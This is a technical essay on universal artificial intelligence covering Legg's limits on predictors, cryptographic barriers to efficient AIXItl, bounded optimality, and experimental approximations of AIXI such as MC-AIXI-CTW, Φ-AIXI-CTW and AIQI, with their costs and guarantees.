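No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so Legg asks whether a simple predictor could at least learn all simple sequences. He measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's by the length of the shortest program that computes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it.

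His first result is that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant. The proof uses the diagonal sequence, which can be generated from only the predictor's code and an instruction to reverse each bit it predicts. If the predictor had 500 bits and the instruction took 50, the predictor would fail on a sequence with a complexity of at most 550, so it couldn't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000.

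A predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every infinite sequence generated by a program of at most n bits. Legg's predictor stores the number of such programs that keep producing output forever. At each step, it runs all programs of at most n bits until that many have printed enough symbols to predict the next one, then follows the first that agrees with the observations. Eventually, only the programs that never stop producing output print enough symbols, and the predictor settles on a correct one. The stored number takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can compute it, much like the number that identifies a faster program in Blum's speed-up theorem.

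This seems to conflict with AIXItl, whose code is tiny compared with the programs it can handle, but short code can handle long programs if it has enough computation time. Legg describes one fixed, simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2^n steps, for all sufficiently large n. After n bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It takes the first program that reproduces the observed bits and prints another, and uses that next bit as its prediction. After 40 bits, this can take about 5 · 10^24 steps, but the predictor's code stays the same length.

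Replacing 2^n with a faster-growing function such as 2^(2^n) doesn't change the result. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore the ones that are practically impossible to generate. Legg's theorem seriously limits universality in the strict sense, but it has little bearing on agents that compete only with programs of limited speed.

His second result is that for any consistent, sufficiently rich formal system, there is a number m such that for n > m, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one about such a predictor, then print the predictor's code. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is only about 20, so the predictor would have a much shorter description than the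 first theorem allows.

Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. He extends both results to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict the rewards that its actions will bring. He concludes that beyond some level of generality, researchers must develop prediction algorithms mainly by experiment. The proofs about AIXItl and the auction avoid this limit because their comparison classes exclude slow programs.

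### Could the factor 2^l become polynomial?

For l = 100 and t = 10^9, AIXItl needs about 10^39 steps per cycle. An agent that needed only l² · t steps would take 10^13, but it could probably also break common encryption methods.

In Hutter's RSA encryption example, a program that already contains one of the two secret primes decrypts quickly and is only slightly longer than the prime. AIXI would need very little data to learn decryption even without such a program, because a short but very slow program can find the primes by trial division.

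Suppose an agent could match the rewards of every short, fast program in time polynomial in l and t. An attacker could encrypt many messages with the public key and reward the agent for each correct decryption. The program that contains the prime would earn every reward, so the agent would have to learn to decrypt too. The attacker could then use the agent to decrypt other people's messages.

The general argument uses pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that expand a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed and the generator's code each have 1,000 bits, and the output has a million bits.

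1. A program of about 2,000 bits, which contains the seed and the generator, prints the whole output quickly.
2. A weighted vote over all fast programs of this length makes at most about 2,000 errors on the output. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, and the right program starts with a weight of 2^−2,000.
3. On a million real coin tosses, any predictor makes about 500,000 errors.
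4. If a polynomial-time learner had a similar guarantee, counting its errors would reveal whether a string came from the generator. Even a guarantee of at most 400,000 errors would be enough.

The vote in step 2 takes about 2^2,000 times as long as running one program, so it is too slow to break the generator. The same argument applies to agents like AIXItl if their claims are always valid. A valid claim can't exceed ξ(h) times the highest possible reward, which is about 2^−1,000,000 for a typical history of a million coin tosses. If the history came from the generator, a program that contains the seed could validly claim about 2^−2,000. A polynomial-time agent that always matched such claims, and made only valid claims itself, would again distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

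The argument requires one-way functions to exist. These are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert them on more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, but most modern cryptography depends on them. Any one-way function is enough to construct a pseudorandom generator.

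Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that the assumption is also necessary in an important case. In "universal extrapolation", one is given the output of an efficient random process and must sample, with nearly the correct probabilities, random bits that could have produced it. With such bits, one can run the process further and sample what comes next. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates their theorem that universal extrapolation is possible, for infinitely many input lengths, exactly when one-way functions don't exist. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), one-way functions also exist exactly when it is hard to compute, for typical strings, the length of the shortest program that prints them within a polynomial time limit.

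The cryptographic argument rules out a polynomial factor, but it doesn't show that the factor must be as large as 2^l. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves an exponential lower bound for searches, including Levin search, whose only information about a candidate program is a score, such as how much of a sequence it reproduces. In one of Silva's examples, a program has k unknown binary settings, and every wrong combination scores zero. For k = 20, a search by score needs about 524,000 attempts on average, while a method that reads the data directly finds each setting with a few arithmetic operations. Some methods can therefore avoid exponential search for some kinds of programs, but if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method misses some short, fast programs.

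Efficient learning remains possible if the learner doesn't have to predict everything. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees a series of data points and has to predict a label for each one. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the data points, and a fixed rule from a limited class determines the labels. For example, the rule might give the label 1 to numbers above an unknown threshold. Given a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with the examples so far, one algorithm learns to predict the labels in polynomial time for every such process. Its average error tends to zero even if the data points themselves are unpredictable. The paper compares this result to Levin search, but the result doesn't yield a universal agent, because it assumes that neither the data nor the rule reacts to the learner.

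### Bounded optimality

If no computable agent can be optimal in every environment, we can still look for the best program that a given computer can run. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a program as bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine achieves a higher expected value in a given set of environments. A chess program that takes 10^50 times too long to find the perfect move is not bounded-optimal, because its value includes the consequences of moving late.

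A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them plays the best chess possible on that machine under tournament conditions. Knowing that it exists doesn't make it easy to find. The designer must also specify the environments and their probabilities, so a bounded-optimal agent isn't universal unless the set of environments is very large.

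Russell and Subramanian find bounded-optimal programs for simple tasks, such as a machine that sorts letters before the next one arrives. Suppose three decision rules achieve qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 seconds, running the first rule and then the second gives an expected quality of 0.25, while running only the slowest rule gives 0.21.

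Exact bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. The constant k must be the same for all competing programs.

One program can meet this standard for every possible deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result so far. Suppose the real deadline is T seconds. The first program designed for a deadline of at least T seconds runs for less than 2T seconds, and it and all earlier programs together take less than 4T seconds. A machine four times faster therefore finishes all of them in time. The phases of Levin search use the same doubling, which leads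 to the same factor of 4.

With the three rules above, this schedule runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule. On a machine four times faster, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, for an expected quality of about 0.55. On the original machine, its expected quality would be only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the program designed for this distribution of deadlines.

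The schedule needs a signal when the deadline arrives or, if there is a fixed time penalty instead, a quality threshold for stopping. It also needs the best program for each deadline, or at least an asymptotically optimal one, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find these programs. Under the definition, trying all 2^(2^26) programs on the 8-megabyte computer would add only a constant factor, but Russell and Subramanian consider the asymptotic standard satisfactory only if k isn't enormous.

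## What the constructions cost and what has been run

AIXItl's factor of 2^l counts as a constant because it doesn't grow with the agent's age. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, just enough to store the text "hello, world", and each runs for 10^9 steps per cycle, AIXItl needs 2^100 · 10^9 steps, or about 1.3 · 10^39, to choose one action. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would take about 4 · 10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

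### Time and memory

The table uses the same time bound and machine. Its memory figures assume that AIXItl accepts nearly all programs and that each stores one kilobyte of data between cycles.

| Length bound l | Time per action | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 millisecond | 1 gigabyte |
| 30 bits | 1 second | 1 terabyte |
| 50 bits | 13 days | 1 million terabytes |
| 64 bits | 585 years | 18 billion terabytes |
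| 100 bits | 4 · 10^13 years | 10^21 terabytes |

A kilobyte is a modest assumption, because a program that spends all its steps writing on new cells fills 10^9 of them per cycle. With l = 100, AIXItl could then need 1.3 · 10^39 additional cells for every action, or about 25 billion tonnes of carbon at one atom per cell.

AIXItl could save most of this memory by discarding the tapes and rerunning the programs one at a time on the whole history. It would then need only one work tape and the list of admitted programs, but cycle 1,000 would take 1,000 times as long as cycle 1.

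Setup takes far more computation than acting. With a proof bound of l_P = 1,000, it takes about 10^307 steps, enough for 10^268 cycles of acting with l = 100. In a year, the same machine could check all proofs of up to 72 bits, or nine characters, which is too short even to specify a typical 100-bit program.

Faster hardware helps very little. Each doubling of speed adds one bit to l, or about one bit to l_P. The machine in the table can handle l = 29 when acting once per second, so reaching l = 100 would take about 70 more doublings, or 140 years at one doubling every two years. Allowing proofs one character longer takes eight doublings. The designer can also trade length for time while keeping the total computation the same, for example by making l 20 bits smaller and letting each program run a million times longer.

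### Moving the cost elsewhere

Hutter thinks it would be very hard to remove the factor of 2^l while keeping AIXItl universal, but he mentions his algorithm M as a theoretical way around it. M could take AIXItl as its specification and run a provably equivalent faster program, if one exists. The exponential part of M's running time is mainly the time it takes to find a proof, about 10^308 steps in the matrix example. M spends this time only once, so it no longer multiplies the running time.

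Follow or Explore shifts the time burden to learning, since even a 10-bit program can't take control until step 2^160. If one-way functions exist, no redesign can make the time required polynomial for all short, fast programs.

The remaining option is to leave most programs out of the comparison class. The agents that researchers have run all do this or give up the guarantee. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up the guarantee by replacing proofs with tests. Follow or Explore used 16 experts in its matrix games. MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known approximation of AIXI, replaces programs with a much simpler kind of model.

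### Context trees instead of programs

Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and others developed MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces full planning with Monte Carlo search (MC) and the mixture over programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression. They first circulated *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* in September 2009, and the full journal version appeared in January 2011. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account, describes the agent as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

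The agent writes its history as a string of bits, and a context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree may ignore the past completely, distinguish two cases by the last bit, or split these cases further by earlier bits, down to a maximum depth D. Each leaf of the tree counts the bits that have followed its context. After a ones and b zeros, it gives the next 1 a probability of

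(a + ½) / (a + b + 1)

Suppose zeros and ones have alternated, so that a 1 has followed a 0 eight times and a 0 has followed a 1 eight times. A tree that uses no context has counted eight of each and predicts a 1 with probability 50 per cent. A tree that uses the last bit as context has counted only ones after a 0, so after the next 0 it predicts a 1 with probability 8.5/9, or about 94 per cent.

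There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most 5, and each further level roughly squares this number. Context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, giving small trees more weight, and yet it updates only six nodes for each new bit. Every node above the maximum depth computes

P(node) = ½ · P_count(node) + ½ · P(branch for 0) · P(branch for 1)

Here P is the probability of all the bits that have followed the node's context so far, and P_count is their probability according to the node's own counts. One half of the sum covers the trees that stop at this node, and the other covers those that split there. Because the trees share branches, a single calculation evaluates them all. Arbitrary programs share no such structure, so a mixture over them has to run each one separately.

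The 2011 version uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. In its largest test, with D = 96 and 24 bits per percept, it updates about 2,600 nodes to learn from each percept.

### Sampling possible futures

Planning is still infeasible if the agent examines every future. In that same test, looking four cycles ahead allows up to 2^104 combinations of action and percept codes. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures instead:

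1. Starting from the current history, it chooses actions that have brought high rewards in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It draws each percept from the mixture of context trees.
2. When it reaches a history that it hasn't simulated before, it adds this history to its search tree and continues with random actions up to the horizon.
3. It adds the total reward to the running average of every action it chose along the way.

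When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, these averages would converge to the values of full planning. In practice, the horizon is too short for planning to produce enough exploration, so Veness and colleagues also have the agent sometimes act at random while it learns.

### The nine tests

The agent started each test without knowing the rules. The table lists what the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally in eight of the nine environments on an eight-core workstation.

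| Environment | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
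| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In the tiger problem, there is gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also listen, which deducts one point and correctly reveals the tiger's position 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, listening is useful only while the agent is sitting, and it can open a door only while standing, so it has to plan a longer series of actions.

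MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two earlier general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. The tests provide more evidence about its learning than about its planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the search tree with a simpler method that averages random continuations of each action, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in the extended tiger problem and from 0.25 to 0.20 in biased rock-paper-scissors, and hardly changed in the other six environments. They attribute the many close results to their "modest set of test domains", in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

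The ninth test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze without a map. It sees only the adjacent walls and whatever food or ghosts are in a straight line from it, and it can smell food nearby. Over 250,000 cycles, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. More experience and more simulations both improved its score. Nobody knows the optimal policy for this game, so we can't tell how close the agent came to it.

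### The guarantee that remains

MC-AIXI-CTW's guarantee covers environments in which the next percept depends only on the last n cycles and the current action, with fixed probabilities. If the context trees are deep enough for such an environment, the average squared error in the agent's estimate of any fixed policy's value shrinks like (log b)/b over a lifetime of b cycles. Veness and colleagues argue that if every mistake can also be undone, the agent's average reward approaches the optimum. They concede that this argument isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem it uses covers only countable classes of models and the counts in the leaves represent uncountably many.

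The optimality theorem is about an agent that plans to the end of its life, whereas the tested agent looked between 2 and 12 cycles ahead. The theorem is a reason to expect good behaviour from the design, but it doesn't apply to the program that played Pac-Man.

The loss of universality is large. In the Pac-Man test, one cycle takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four earlier cycles, and the agent's model can't use a ghost's position from five cycles ago. A very short program can describe an environment that looks the same in every cycle and gives a reward every hundredth cycle, but these trees can't learn it because the last 96 bits usually contain no information about when the reward is due. Veness and colleagues also say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

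### Questions about the whole history

One way to enlarge the class is to let the trees split on features other than recent bits. Veness and colleagues suggested using predicates, which are arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether more than a tenth of all recent medical tests were positive. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). It first selects the predicates that best distinguish high from low rewards, then applies context tree weighting to the answers.

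After four simpler tests, the agent had to control an epidemic in a simulated network of 1,133 people. At each step, every person tests positive, tests negative or goes untested, which allows about 10^540 observations. The agent can do nothing, vaccinate a group or quarantine the most central people, and it is penalized for infections and for the measures it takes. It had 1,489 predicates to choose from.

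The agent learned sensible strategies. It relied on quarantine when vaccines were weak and mainly on vaccination when they were strong, and it learned to end epidemics early. But Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour was not optimal, except perhaps in one experiment. In another, it kept vaccinating people who could gain no further immunity, because the predicates didn't give it enough information to tell that this was useless. When a standard method selected the predicates, the agent did not improve.

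Φ-AIXI-CTW can learn only what its predicates can express, so much of the difficulty shifts from searching among programs to finding good predicates. It outperformed two older methods based on decision trees in the epidemic test, but we can't infer from this result how it would do against other modern learning methods.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) presents DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that can receive knowledge from an outside source, such as a human expert, while it is running. The agent turns this knowledge into new candidate models of the environment, so the comparison class can now grow during the agent's life, but only as fast as the source supplies useful knowledge. The agent's value provably converges relative to the best available sequence of models. In tests that again included epidemics on large networks, it adapted quickly to useful new knowledge.

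### Universal agents that don't plan

Other recent work keeps a universal class but removes the planning tree. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns models of the environment and its own behaviour. It estimates each action's value by simulating how it would continue, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore doesn't have to find the best action at every future step.

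Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They repair it by making the agent occasionally take a random action. They give a proof for this version, but not a working program.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, which they describe as the first universal agent without a model of the environment. For each action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. The true reward is available only H cycles later, so AIQI can't add it to its history straight away. They solve this by using N predictors in turn, with N at least as large as H. Each one makes a prediction only every N cycles, by which time the result of its previous prediction is available.

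Their theorem states that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen distance ε of the optimal value. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, its conditions are:

- H = 917 cycles
- at least 1,307 predictors
- at least 10,000 possible levels of predicted reward
- random exploration in at most one cycle in 10,000

The theorem puts no limit on how long "eventually" is. The proof must control the predictors' errors along sequences of up to 391 actions that the agent may take only by chance. With two possible actions, the proof's bound applies only once a measure of these errors has fallen to about 10^−1,682. AIQI might do well much sooner, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

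AIQI's theorem also requires a "grain of truth": the predictors' class must contain the true probabilities of AIQI's own future rewards. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. An ordinary program can't simply call such a device. Kim and Lee ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, which the theorem covers only if the approximation's smaller class still contains a grain of truth.

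AIQI also differs from AIXI when it takes over from another agent. It learns the value of each action under the policy that produced the history, so if that policy played badly, AIQI can learn that a good opening move is worthless. AIXI learns about the environment and can plan a better continuation. Kim and Lee construct cases in which some policy becomes optimal when continuing from another agent's history, but AIQI does not become even approximately optimal.

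*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions AIXI's assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The paper analyses "joint AIXI", which uses a universal distribution to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The results are purely theoretical, some positive and some negative.

| Agent | Run or proved | What happened to universality |
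|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | run on nine environments; partial guarantee | only environments predictable from recent cycles |
| Φ-AIXI-CTW | run on epidemics and four simpler tasks | limited to what its predicates express |
| DynamicHedgeAIXI | run on epidemics and other tasks; guarantee proved | limited to the models available so far |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | proved | kept, if its classes contain the environment and its own policy |
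| AIQI | proved; approximation run | kept in theory, with a reflective oracle |
| Joint AIXI | analysed in theory | universal distribution over actions and percepts |

### Are infeasible agents worth studying?

Hutter begins his case for AIXI and AIXItl by claiming that unlimited computation would not make AI trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define what a good move is, but it wouldn't by itself solve driving a car or surviving in nature, where even stating the problem precisely is hard. AIXI formalizes the problem for all computable environments at once, and Hutter calls reducing AI to "(mere) computational questions" a "nontrivial result". He adds that a formal theory can be a great step towards a solution even if nobody can compute what it describes.

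Veness and colleagues likewise regard AIXI as a principle rather than an algorithm. They compare it to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice when computation is unlimited and can guide the design of practical methods.

The objection is that this theory removes almost everything that makes AI difficult. On this view, intelligence is largely the ability to find good actions without trying everything, whereas AIXItl searches exhaustively. Its theorem would hold even if the best 100-bit program performed poorly, because the construction doesn't depend on how good programs work.

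Hutter concedes important points to this view. He writes that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level" and that this is not a practical solution. He also suggests that evolution may have stored an enormous amount of computation in our genes, and that no simple algorithm may be able to recover it in a reasonable time. One could copy that information into an AI system, but he admits that the theory would still be missing "the important part".

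The two sides partly answer different questions. AIXI has been productive as a definition because it gave researchers a precise ideal to examine. This let them prove that some goals are out of reach for every computable agent, and discover that the choice of programming language can ruin even an ideal agent. But the same results weaken Hutter's claim that only computational questions remain, since more computation doesn't correct a bad choice of language.

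The theory has been less useful as a guide to building agents. MC-AIXI-CTW took its overall structure from AIXI, along with a bound on prediction error that holds for any mixture, but the two methods that made it feasible came from data compression and game search. Yang-Zhao and colleagues see their epidemic results as strong evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents, but those results depended heavily on which predicates the agent used. Theory followed practice in the case of model-free learning, which was already the dominant approach in practical reinforcement learning when Kim and Lee developed a universal version.

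Hutter calls running all short programs side by side an elementary idea and considers the rule for choosing among them the crucial part of AIXItl. MC-AIXI-CTW, Φ-AIXI-CTW and AIQI don't use that rule. They estimate values from learned predictions, with no proof that the estimates aren't too high.
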